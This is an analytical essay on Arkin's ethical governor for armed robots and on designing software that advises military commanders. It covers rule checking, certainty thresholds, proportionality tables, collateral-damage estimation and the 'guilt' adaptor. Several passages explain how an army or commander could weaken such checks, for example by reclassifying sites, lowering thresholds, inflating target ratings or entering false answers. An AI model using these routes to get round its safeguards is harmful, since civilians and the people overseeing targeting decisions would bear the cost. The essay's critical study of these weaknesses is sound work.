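1. The software combines sensor data, maps, mission information and the proposed action, and turns them into logical statements such as "the target is within the kill zone". (A kill zone is an area where the mission's orders allow attacks.) It stores these statements in a shared memory called the evidence blackboard.
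2. It tests whether the system has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It retrieves the active rules and tests the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It tests the obligations. If none of them applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It looks for a weapon and a release position that keep expected civilian harm acceptable, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

The software rebuilds its evidence each time the controller proposes an action, so a change in the scene can change the result. When the software blocks an attack, it withholds the command from the weapon and reports to the robot's planning software which rule caused the block, so that the robot or a human can make another plan.

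If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner, which would have been the right answer to the instruction in the Apache footage. But this response is built into the program and isn't one of its rules. The rule format cannot express a duty to do something other than attack, although the laws of war contain many such duties, for example to collect the wounded and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians of an attack that may affect them. An adviser that used the same format could tell a commander what the law forbids and what the orders require, but not that the law requires warning the residents first.

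Copying the rules out of the procedure carries another risk. The cemetery rule is written to apply only if the system has identified the target. This does no harm in the governor, because the second step has already stopped any attack on an unidentified target. But if a designer moved the rule into an adviser without that step, a commander who planned to shell an unidentified group beside a mosque would get no warning from the rule.

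The prototype used propositional logic, a simple system that joins whole statements with AND, OR and NOT but cannot represent their parts. Arkin and colleagues later wrote that the task requires only first-order predicate logic, which can also refer to individual things and their relations, as in "some building within 200 metres is a place of worship". They thought deontic logic, the formal logic of duty and permission, was better suited to healthcare or intimate relationships, which require deeper reasoning. Simple logic is useful in a machine that advises commanders because a legal officer with no training in computing can trace why a warning appeared.

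### How certain the machine must be

The system is supposed to assign each object it perceives a class, such as "combatant", and a level of certainty. Someone sets a certainty threshold for each class before the mission. If the threshold for "combatant" is 0.9 and the system's certainty that a figure is a combatant is 0.85, the robot is not allowed to attack, but it can move to get a better view. The designers had not chosen a method for combining the robot's observations with outside intelligence, though they expected it to use probabilities.

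A threshold that sounds strict can still allow many mistakes. NBC News counted 190 men in its photograph of the real gathering at the cemetery. Suppose a machine gave each man a 95% probability of being a fighter, and those probabilities were accurate. On average, nine or ten of the men would not be fighters, and at a funeral some of them might well be relatives. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether it applies to each person or to the group as a whole.

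Caution also calls for a high threshold for some classes and a low one for others. A robot should be very sure that a man is a combatant before it fires, but a 30% chance that a building is a hospital is already a good reason to hold fire. The design allows a different threshold for each class, so it can handle this if whoever sets the thresholds keeps the difference in mind.

Once a target passes the threshold, the rules use only the statement "target is discriminated", which is the same at 91% certainty as at 99%. An adviser can easily improve on this by showing the commander the certainty along with the result, since a human can weigh doubt that a yes-or-no rule leaves out.

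### The cemetery scenario

In the test, a simulated drone flies along a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones, one of which contains a cemetery. The team programmed the drone's controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

The drone finds a group of fighters at a funeral, and the controller proposes to attack. The software's evidence includes four statements: the target is within the kill zone, it is discriminated, it is close to a cultural landmark, and it is a muster, meaning a gathering of soldiers. The rules of engagement prohibit attacks outside the mission's boundaries, but the fighters are inside them, so this prohibition does not apply. Both conditions of the cultural-property prohibition are met, so the governor blocks the attack without checking the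 obligations. The drone flies on, and the system shows the human commander the reason.

The governor therefore followed its rules. The scenario is weak evidence that it would improve on human conduct, because it re-enacts a case in which people held their fire. A case in which people attacked unlawfully would be a harder and more useful test.

The machine and the humans reached the same result, but perhaps for different reasons. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the military gave no reason for the decision in its statement, but said that coalition forces "hold themselves to a higher moral and ethical standard than their enemies". CBS News also reported that defence officials had repeatedly refused to promise that their forces could always avoid religious and cultural sites, because militants often take cover there. The coded rule contains no exception, so forces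 that followed it would always have to avoid these sites.

### The coded rule and the treaty text

The rule's full description lists historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charitable purposes. The list closely follows an article of the Hague Regulations of 1907, a treaty on the conduct of war. The article requires attackers to spare such buildings as far as possible, "provided they are not being used at the time for military purposes". The coded rule leaves out both qualifications. If snipers fire from a minaret, the coded rule forbids attacking them, but the treaty may allow it, subject to other rules such as proportionality.

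The rule also protects more than the treaty does. The article covers the buildings themselves, not every target near them, and its list does not mention cemeteries. Someone on the team made the humane decision to count a cemetery as a cultural landmark, but a commander who saw "laws of war" given as the origin of the warning would not know that this was an interpretation. If NBC News was right that the rules of engagement prevented the real attack, the prohibition belonged in short-term memory.

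The hospital rule has a similar gap. Its description reproduces an article of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which says civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack. Under the next article, a hospital loses its protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties. But the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the warning is ignored. A programmer could write this exception as a few more statements joined by AND, but a human would still have to decide how much time is reasonable.

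The two rules also treat closeness differently. Fighters near a cemetery may not be attacked with any weapon. In a companion scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, and no prohibition blocks the attack at the rule-checking stage. The governor only has to find a release position from which the blast misses the hospital. The laws of war protect hospitals at least as strongly as cemeteries, so the difference comes from how the team worded the rules.

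A rule stricter than the law is mostly a safe mistake in a filter on a robot, though an enemy who learned of it could park beside museums to avoid attack. The same mistake does more harm in a machine that advises commanders, because its warnings would describe attacks as illegal when the law may allow them. After a military lawyer has corrected the machine a few times, a commander will probably take its next warning less seriously, even if that one is right.

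The obvious fix is to add the exception, so that the rule applies only if the site is not in military use. But the result then depends on whether the site is in military use, which the logic can't determine. For example, it can't settle whether a mosque is in military use if a lookout with a radio stands on its roof, or if a wounded fighter is sheltering inside.

### Classification comes before the rules

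Critics of the governor can generalise from this example. The difficult judgements are whether a man is a fighter, whether a building is in military use, and whether a wounded soldier has stopped fighting. Someone or something makes these judgements before the software applies a rule, which leaves the software only simple logic to carry out.

The published tests do not answer this objection, because the system received the classifications in advance. Dennis and Fisher (2018) make this point about the governor's case studies in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. They found that the other systems they surveyed either used very simple methods to interpret the situation or also received the information ready-made.

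Arkin's team openly stated as a major assumption that machines can distinguish targets accurately despite the fog of war, and they quantified their own uncertainty. They conceded that machines could not yet do this in most situations, but expected them to outperform people eventually because of faster processing, better sensors and data from many vantage points.

These are good reasons to expect progress in recognising objects, but weaker ones where the law depends on a person's role or intention. A better camera can show that a man is carrying a rifle, but it may not show whether he is an insurgent or a farmer guarding sheep. Some of the missing evidence, such as what he did yesterday or whom he answers to, is outside the picture.

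Machine learning may improve the classifications but makes them harder to inspect. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) observes that ethical decisions often depend on how a system classifies objects, and that people find it increasingly hard to understand how deep-learning software arrives at its classifications. Engineers can measure how often a classifier is wrong without understanding its inner workings, and a commander can often look at the same image, so Spiegel goes too far in concluding that the resulting decisions are uncontrollable. But opaque classifications do limit what the governor's clear rules can explain. The commander can see that the attack is forbidden because the building is a mosque, yet perhaps not why the machine classified it as one.

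The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejects the whole concept of an ethical governor. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Reisener and Lehr (2012) interviewed him about an article that asks whether the concept is philosophically sound. They report that the article firmly dismisses the idea of war drones that act morally. The title comes from Matthias's remark that using autonomous war robots could be justifiable only in an alternative universe.

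Matthias also wrote the earlier paper that criticised the comparison with Watt's steam governor and argued that an army has a motive to loosen its own ethical limits. An army could do this without changing the rules, by changing how the machine classifies people and places. It could weaken the rule on cultural property by leaving cemeteries off the map of landmarks, or lower the certainty it requires to classify someone as a "combatant". An inspector who read only the rules would miss these changes. Matthias's rejection concerns robots that fire, so it does not settle whether an adviser is worth building, but an adviser's inspectors would also have to check its maps and thresholds.

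### Replies and wider rule sets

Unlike an autonomous robot, an adviser can meet the classification objection by asking the commander to classify the target. It might report that the target is next to a mosque, ask whether anyone is using the mosque for military purposes, and apply the rule to the answer. The question ensures that the commander does not forget to make this hard judgement. Such a prompt would have helped the troops in the Army survey who did not know how to respond to an ethical situation. It would do less for a crew like that of the Vincennes, whose mistake was the classification itself. A commander could also give a false answer to clear the warning, though the system can record that answer.

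Dennis and Fisher propose a different division of work, in which several programs each gather evidence about one ethical feature of the situation and a single "arbiter" applies explicit rules to what they find. In a military version, one program might estimate whether people are combatants and another might keep track of protected buildings. Both tasks would still be hard, but engineers could test each program by itself and replace the weak ones without rewriting the legal rules. Dennis and Fisher also note that a system advising a committee would have minutes to reason, while a robot may have a fraction of a second. A planning staff could therefore use slower and more careful methods than the governor.

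Arkin's group has built one system of this general kind for civilian use. It monitors a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. The disease can take away control of the face, so the caregiver misses the patient's feelings and the relationship suffers. The software turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements, and its rules then select a spoken comment or a gesture. Like an adviser, it addresses people rather than blocking a weapon. It also has the classification problem on a small scale, because a raised voice can mean anger or that someone is hard of hearing.

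The governor is built on the assumption that doing nothing is always acceptable, so it never has to choose between two bad options. A commander whose soldiers are under fire from a mosque cannot assume this. Other systems in the same survey address this weakness. Ethan, a program that Dennis helped to build for unmanned aircraft, ranks plans by the ethical principles they would violate, such as a rule against colliding with people. Its developers used model checking, which examines all the possible runs of a program, to prove that Ethan chooses a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse.

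This kind of ranking could help a commander choose among lawful plans. It should not replace the prohibitions, because the laws of war do not generally excuse a forbidden attack just because the alternatives had serious drawbacks. An advisory system should first mark the unlawful plans and then rank the rest.

Another program, GenEth, learns its principle from medical ethicists' judgements of sample cases. It works out how much of one consideration, such as privacy, they would give up for another, such as a patient's safety. Dennis and Fisher report that it can explain its choices using these comparisons. Military lawyers could perhaps train a similar program on terms the treaties leave vague, such as "military purposes". The program would then also learn the lawyers' shared habits, including any tendency to favour their own side.

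Sean Welsh, who works on machine ethics, has produced the most direct extension of the governor. Welsh combines several moral theories, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, virtue ethics, which looks at character, and contractualism, which looks for principles that people could agree on. The test problems include traffic, bars, rescues and sacrifices as well as military cases. This addresses the complaint that a governor built on the laws of war can handle only war. The objection about classification remains and may be harder to meet, because a system that considers needs and agreements has to recognise them as well as combatants and hospitals.

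For commanders, a wider moral theory also has less authority than the law. In Arkin's survey, 84% of respondents agreed that ethical standards of some kind apply to soldiers, and 72% that they apply to robots. Respondents were more likely to accept more concrete standards, and they thought the laws of war the most applicable and additional moral standards the least. An adviser that goes beyond the law should therefore present its moral concerns separately from its legal warnings, so that a commander who rejects the moral theory does not also dismiss the warnings.

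The more recent work by Arkin and colleagues makes a similar separation. They give a weapon a number for legal compliance, with a military lawyer defining the minimum, and add letters for ethical abilities beyond it, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths. The score is based on a graph that starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically and divides it into smaller and smaller claims until observations can prove each one. The designers of an adviser could treat the claim "this site is in military use" the same way, by having lawyers agree in advance which observations would prove it and which would only justify a question to the commander.

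## Predicting harm and weighing it against military need

A target can pass every coded rule and still be unlawful to attack because the attack would do too much harm to civilians. To warn a commander of this, a machine adviser needs a forecast of the harm and a standard for judging whether it is excessive relative to the target's military value. Engineers can test the forecast against what later happens, but they have no similar way to test the standard.

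### The governor's search

The governor forecasts harm in its last step, after the rules have allowed an attack. It starts with the most effective weapon and goes through the positions from which the aircraft could release it and still destroy the target. It discards any position from which the attack would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital. It then estimates what the designers called "carnage" for each remaining position and keeps the one with the lowest figure. The estimate includes damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly forces and enemy fighters, although the legal rule of proportionality does not count enemy fighters.

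The software then checks whether this much harm is acceptable for this target. If so, the search ends and the robot may fire. If not, the software tries the next, less effective weapon. It blocks the attack if no weapon is left.

The check uses the table below, whose values Arkin's team called purely hypothetical. "Collateral damage" is harm to civilians and their property from an attack aimed at something else. "Military necessity" here means how much the mission depends on destroying the target, which is closer to what lawyers call military advantage than to the legal rule of necessity.

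| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

At level 5, the table sets no upper limit on civilian harm, so an attack that would kill hundreds of civilians passes if someone has given the target that rating. Under the law, no target is important enough to justify any amount of harm.

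The search can also stop too early. It finds the least harmful way to use the most effective weapon that passes, which may not be the least harmful attack. If a bomb that would probably kill one civilian is acceptable, the software never checks a smaller weapon that might kill nobody. This only partly satisfies Walzer's demand for a deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths. An adviser can fix this simply by searching all the weapons and showing the commander the expected harm and chance of success for each. It should also include waiting as an option, since the governor's search varies the weapon and position but not the time.

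### The convoy, the flats and the taxi

In the convoy scenario, the simulated drone finds enemy vehicles with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The attack passes the rule check, so the governor begins its search.

The governor rejects one release position for a guided bomb because damaging the hospital would break a rule. It rejects positions that would damage the flats because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. The software eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, but none that avoids civilian casualties altogether. The governor allows the attack from the selected position, although the people in the taxi may die.

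The hospital and the flats both survive, but only the hospital has its own rule. If someone had rated the convoy at level 5, the table would have allowed high collateral damage and would not have protected the families in the flats.

The team describes the rating inconsistently. It first gives targets in this mission a necessity of 2 and calls that "relatively low", then calls the necessity "moderate" when it explains why the drone may accept limited harm. If deaths in the taxi count as low collateral damage, the attack is permissible at level 2 and also at level 3, the natural reading of "moderate". At level 1 the governor would have blocked it. If the vehicle had been a full minibus and the harm had counted as medium, the governor would have blocked the attack at level 2 and allowed it at level 3. A one-level difference in the rating, like the one in the team's description, can therefore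 decide whether civilians die.

An autonomous robot acts on the convoy's rating, whereas an advisory system could warn the commander that the taxi may be occupied and that the attack would fail the test if the convoy were rated one level less important. This gives the commander a reason to reconsider the rating. But a commander determined to attack would also learn which number to change, so the system should record who set the rating and when.

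### Lives and advantage share no unit

Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It gives no numbers. One can count dead civilians, but the military advantage may be a bridge, a day's delay to the enemy or the death of a skilled bomb-maker. There is no set rate for weighing these advantages against lives, so whoever fills in the table has to invent one.

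Military lawyers and officers generally treat weighing harm against military need as a commander's judgement about a particular attack. Baldor reports in *New war rules emphasize need to avoid civilian casualties* that the Pentagon's revised law-of-war manual includes a section on the need for commanders to do this. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily in 2021 that before the attacks of September 2001, proportionality was "largely a judgment call". Armed drones then gave headquarters live video and time to argue, and in Gersten's view lawyers began trying to quantify a moral dilemma.

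Armies that accept the same rule also apply it very differently. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, concludes from a strike on Jabalia that the Israeli military's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times that of the United States in its war against Islamic State. The text of the law therefore cannot supply the values in the table. An army could choose very lenient values, and its adviser would then report every attack that met them as proportionate.

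The problem remains when a person and a machine share the judgement. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a planning cell where a human operator and an AI agent assess proportionality together. The pair at first reached a lawful balance, but it broke down when the environment became very uncertain, as the expected military advantage fell below zero while collateral damage stayed high. The model ties military advantage partly to how much authority people delegate, so the breakdown reflects that assumption and may not occur with real officers. Still, the simulation illustrates that a balance struck early in an operation can become unlawful as information gets worse.

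The objection holds against treating the table as a final verdict, but some comparisons are clear even without a common unit. For example, destroying one lorry does not justify flattening an occupied school. An adviser could mark clearly justified and clearly excessive attacks, and label the rest as decisions for the commander. The governor's table cannot do this because its only options are "allowed" and "blocked".

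### How armed forces already estimate civilian harm

Armed forces have had a working procedure of roughly this kind for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) reduces it to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method avoid harming them and still accomplish the mission?
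4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

The first four resemble what the governor does. The fifth leaves the weighing to a commander, who may need to be a more senior one.

Analysts answer the middle questions through up to five levels of analysis. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target. If the area contains nothing that needs protection, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise, they restrict how the attackers may use the weapon and draw the area again. These restrictions can make the mission more dangerous or less likely to succeed, so the level at which the analysts stop gives the commander a rough idea of how much protecting civilians hampers the mission. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties.

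In 2015, an attack needed approval from higher up if the estimate exceeded a set cutoff. This is the best reply to the objection about units, because the cutoff determined only who had to make the judgement and so did not have to express what a life is worth. The Joint Chiefs also warn commanders not to mistake the estimates for "an exact science" and list other factors that may outweigh them. Similarly, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) presents collateral damage estimation as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

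The cutoffs have a less encouraging record. They grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. According to Gersten, a lawyer at a distant headquarters stopped the shot because nobody could prove that the four people near Omar were bodyguards. Afterwards, commanders wanted a limit on civilian deaths agreed in advance. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It later varied with the target, and Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander.

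When Gersten needed a cutoff of 14 or 15, he asked General Lloyd Austin, sometimes in the middle of the night, and Austin always told him to do what he thought best. Perhaps Gersten asked only when the case was strong, but a referral that is always approved provides a record and a pause without adding a second judgement.

The Pentagon dropped the cutoffs in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed and told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected to a cutoff of zero, which is far stricter than the law requires. He thought it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both could be right, since Woods was talking about deaths from airstrikes and Deptula about deaths from the whole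 war. An adviser that forecasts only the harm from the next strike would not account for the deaths caused by a longer war.

The forecasts have known gaps. The American method does not count unknown passers-by, so a taxi driving past the convoy would not appear in the estimate. It also assumes that weapons work as designed and leaves out secondary explosions. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were there. According to the investigating officer, he would have refused if he had known. A warning that nobody had watched the building for two days might have helped, though a better table would not have.

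A more basic problem is misidentified targets, which cause most collateral damage incidents, according to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. If the convoy is actually a line of refugees, the forecast of one or two deaths in the taxi is meaningless. An adviser should therefore show the uncertainty about the target's identity alongside its estimate of harm, because a commander who sees only a low casualty estimate may take it as reassurance about the whole attack.

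Users also need to know how accurate the forecasts have been. Marc Garlasco, who had planned American airstrikes and later investigated others for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military never checks anticipated deaths against actual ones, and that its 2003 estimates for Iraq relied on old census figures. The Pentagon replied that it is generally not practical to isolate the effect of one tool on civilian casualties. But comparing predicted with actual deaths does not require knowing how many lives the tool saved. Larry Lewis, who worked on a civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, called such statistics practical and necessary. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, observes that some people treat the study of harm after a strike as secondary to prevention, although it is how the force learns to prevent more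 harm.

The method is still in use. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a course of about 40 hours that covers the same five levels, and schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material. The course introduces an automated tool only after the final exams. The builder of an adviser can therefore draw on trained analysts and existing data. Researchers have also begun to borrow from this practice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, uses it as a source of thresholds for civilian harm in testing language models.

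### Simulating every option before choosing

The governor forecasts the harm from attacking but not the harm from holding fire, which a commander with soldiers in danger also needs to know. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and colleagues built a robot with a "consequence engine" that compares all the robot's options by simulating each one before the robot acts and scoring the outcome for everyone involved.

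Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, illustrate the idea with a robot and a person walking towards a hole. Being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10, with higher scores being worse. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may choose any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it must choose the action with the least bad outcome for the person. The robot normally avoids collisions, but here it may bump into the person, because a collision scores lower than a fall.

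Winfield's team tested this with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The logic was sound, but the robot often could not reach both in time.

Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the engine so that they could model-check it. Their first model placed a robot and two humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that if it believes a human is in danger and has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. They could not prove that no human ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. In this model one human was always safe and the other fell into the hole about 72% of the time, mostly because the robot's first move took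 it to the far corner, near its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger.

Their second proof was more general. They removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which might or might not lead to any of four bad outcomes, and the model checker checked every combination. The engine selected an action that it predicted would drop a human into the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. It therefore follows its order of priorities whatever the predictions are.

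This guarantee is valuable in an adviser. Engineers could prove, for example, that the software never recommends a plan when its own forecast shows that another would be better for civilians. But the proof takes the predictions as given and doesn't establish whether they are true. In Mosul, a fully verified engine with the same information would have recommended the same strike if the strike had looked best.

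Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it might send a patrol into a village that the patrol can leave only by shooting. It rates a given outcome as equally bad in every context. Someone outside the system also has to set the priorities, again without a common unit for comparing harm with military need.

The engine ranks the parties in strict order, so it needs no exchange rate between them. It first finds the actions that are best for humans, then chooses from those the one that is best for the robot. If a designer applied this to the convoy and ranked civilians above the mission, the engine would reject any attack while someone was in the taxi, unless holding fire put other civilians in at least as much danger. If the mission came first, civilian harm would affect the choice only when two attacks were equally effective. The law lies between these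 orders, because it permits some civilian harm for a large enough military advantage. A consequence engine can therefore supply the forecasts for an adviser, but its strict ranking cannot replace the judgement of proportionality.

### Keeping count of harm

Arkin's ethical adaptor makes the comparison that Garlasco found missing. After each attack, the robot uses its sensors, reports from troops on the ground and other intelligence to estimate the actual damage, then compares this with the governor's forecast. If the harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number called guilt. Criticism from operators can also increase it. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to a variable that changes its behaviour.

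The amount depends on four kinds of harm, each with its own weight. In the team's worked example, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian harm. Ground troops then discover that two civilians have died, and the robot detects that the blast has badly damaged a nearby building.

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 |
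| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what necessity allows | 50 | 1 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what necessity allows | 25 | 1 |

The last two amounts are levels, not counts: the robot had forecast no damage of either kind and the result was low damage, an error of one level. The weighted harms add up to 77. The software multiplies this by 0.75 because the mission has medium importance:

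0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

The maximum guilt is 100, and each class of weapon is disabled at its own lower threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. At 57.75 the robot loses the use of its bombs. It attacks a second target with missiles, again kills more civilians than it forecast, and reaches the maximum. All its weapons then stay off until an operator overrides the restriction or a review takes place after the mission, though the robot can still carry out reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

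These numbers are placeholders, but the adaptor's structure makes it respond mainly to unexpected harm. If the robot had correctly forecast two deaths and a damaged building, and the governor had allowed the attack, the same result would have added no guilt. The deaths of the people in the taxi would not count either, because the governor expected them. This is defensible in a device for correcting bad forecasts, and it complements the governor, since the robot accumulates guilt when it underestimates harm and has its attacks blocked when it overestimates harm. It is a poor model of conscience, because people can feel guilt about deaths they foresaw.

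The multiplier is harder to defend. It is 1 for a mission of low importance and 0.5 for one of high importance, so the same two deaths and damaged building would add 77 in the first case and 38.5 in the second. But the governor already accounts for importance by permitting more harm against valuable targets. The adaptor accounts for it again, after the robot's forecast has proved wrong. A forecasting error is just as large on an important mission, and probably more dangerous, because the robot is using a looser limit.

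An adviser that took weapons away from a human commander would become an enforcer. The useful part is the running comparison of forecast and actual harm, which would let an adviser report that the last two strikes killed more civilians than forecast and suggest a smaller weapon or a wider safety margin for the next. This comparison needs honest counts of the dead, which are often unavailable. Troops happened to be nearby in the example, but Garlasco said that American ground investigations of airstrikes stopped in 2015. An adviser with no reports should treat the harm as unknown, because recording it as zero would make every forecast look accurate. The team also planned for the robot to reflect on the causes of its guilt after a mission and perhaps acquire new prohibitions, but had not built this step. A later paper, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin,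 Borenstein and Wagner, 2019), uses such simulated emotions differently, to mediate when ethical theories disagree about what a robot should do.

A more general measure appeared in May 2026. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, argue that Arkin's governor and Winfield's engine judge single actions or short plans, and so miss the way small departures from acceptable behaviour add up. Their software scores each standard at every moment. A score of zero or more means that the system meets the standard, and a negative score shows how badly it falls short. The deviation D at time t is the weighted sum of the shortfalls, and "mechanical guilt" G is the total over a period T:

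G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T

The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1. Before each action, a filter looks for the smallest change to the system's intended action that would reduce the deviation.

In one simulation, four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. Without the filter, they came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Applying standards to each agent separately made almost no difference (17.9%). Standards for pairs of agents cut the figure to 3.1%, and a further standard for the whole group cut it to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Nothing in the test resembles combat, but a similar problem can arise in military planning. Two units may each plan an acceptable strike near the same village, and only someone who looks at both plans will see that the strikes together would destroy its water supply.

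The formula needs changes to work as a record of harm. If γ is below 1, later violations count for less. With γ at 0.9, a violation ten steps after the start adds only about a third as much as an identical one at the start, so a unit's conduct would seem to matter less the longer it fought. Setting γ to 1 solves this. No term can be negative, so the total can never fall, and a long campaign will tend to score worse than a short one fought in the same way. A commander would learn more if the harm per strike were shown next to the total. Batzorig and colleagues also describe an ideal state in which expected guilt approaches zero over time. A total that never falls can do this only if it is zero from the start and stays there.

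The weights also bring back the exchange rate. The standards may include mission success alongside safety and legal requirements, and the formula adds all the shortfalls together, which puts a failed objective and a dead civilian on the same scale. An adviser can avoid this by keeping a separate total for civilian harm. That total would also have to include deaths that broke no standard, because if ten strikes each kill one civilian within the permitted limit, their shortfalls in this formula add up to zero.

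## Warning the commander and handling overrides

Once an adviser has checked the rules and forecast the harm, it has to show the commander the result in time and in a form the commander will read. Arkin and colleagues designed a responsibility advisor that does this before a mission and again when someone wants to override the ethical governor. They built a prototype of only the pre-mission part, and the override interface remained a design.

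### Five steps before a mission

The prototype is a gatekeeper for MissionLab, and an operator has to go through five steps to start a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identification number and the date of the latest training. A server that stands in for the military's information network checks these details, and the software turns away anyone without authority.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The screen offers a summary and history of each mission and a chance to rehearse it in simulation.
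3. The software shows the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time. The operator ticks a box to confirm each one and then sees background material about it.
4. The software shows, in the same way, any prohibitions that are new or different since the operator's training.
5. The operator types a name to accept final responsibility, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

The obligations get the most attention because only they allow the robot to fire. Arkin and colleagues want each obligation's explanation to cover why the attack is necessary, how the robot identifies combatants, and how it keeps its response proportionate to the threat. Other arrangements require less of the operator, such as one they cite in which a human only supervises an automated weapon and can veto its attacks.

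The design gives prohibitions less attention. It assumes that the operator learned the lasting ones in training, so step 4 covers only the changes. That keeps the list short, but because the laws of war change slowly, a recently trained operator might never see the rule that protects hospitals. The Army's survey in Iraq showed that training is a weak guarantee. An adviser could instead choose prohibitions by relevance. The prototype already uses features of the mission to find its obligations, and the same search could bring up the hospital rule whenever the route passes a hospital.

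Ticking boxes one by one also works only if there are few of them. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin recommended such systems only for very narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. A short list of orders may be enough for those tasks. A headquarters that plans dozens of strikes a day would face hundreds of boxes, and its staff would probably tick them without reading them.

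The five steps collect only the operator's name. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. Storing their names with each rule would be useful, if only because a commander who doubts a warning could then ask whoever wrote the rule behind it.

### Past cases and second opinions

The design calls for precedents as well as rules. The software would search a library of earlier human and robot missions for ones similar to the current mission, and show the operator what expert ethicists thought of them. The operator would have to confirm that they had read these opinions. Arkin and colleagues compare this to getting a second or third opinion before deciding.

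Engineers call the method case-based reasoning. Arkin told Weng that its main attraction was making experts' experience easy to use, and mentioned that the laboratory had once worked with snipers in this way. The method suits questions that coded rules cannot settle, such as whether a mosque is being used for military purposes. A commander might learn something from three earlier cases and how lawyers judged them.

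The prototype's background material consists of news stories about events that raise the same ethical issue, each with a summary, the applicable laws and a relevance rating. Ethicists' opinions appear only in the paper's description of the design, so the part closest to ethical advice may never have been implemented.

A precedent can also mislead. The search software may rate two attacks on convoys near hospitals as similar even though the attackers warned the hospital and waited in only one of them. A relevance rating hides this difference, so a line stating how the old case differs from the present one would help a commander more. Who selects the cases and the ethicists also matters, because if an army fills the library with attacks its own reviewers approved, the search will return precedents that favor approval.

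### The feasibility test

The feasibility test, in which an experimenter played a naive user, checked only whether the software showed all of a mission's obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues report that in the cemetery scenario, the software showed the user an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. In the Apache scenario, in which a drone takes over the crew's mission, it displayed the user's obligations concerning prisoners of war and the laws of war. The team counted both results as successes, but reported no timings, error counts or comparison with anyone who had planned the mission without the adviser.

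This small test raises two problems for a designer. In the cemetery scenario, the user accepts an obligation to attack and then reads a prohibition that covers some of the same targets. The governor settles such conflicts in favour of the prohibition, and an adviser should state plainly that the prohibition takes precedence. The five-step procedure also shows the rule on cultural property only if the rule has changed since the operator's training, so an operator who learned it in training could complete all five steps without seeing it.

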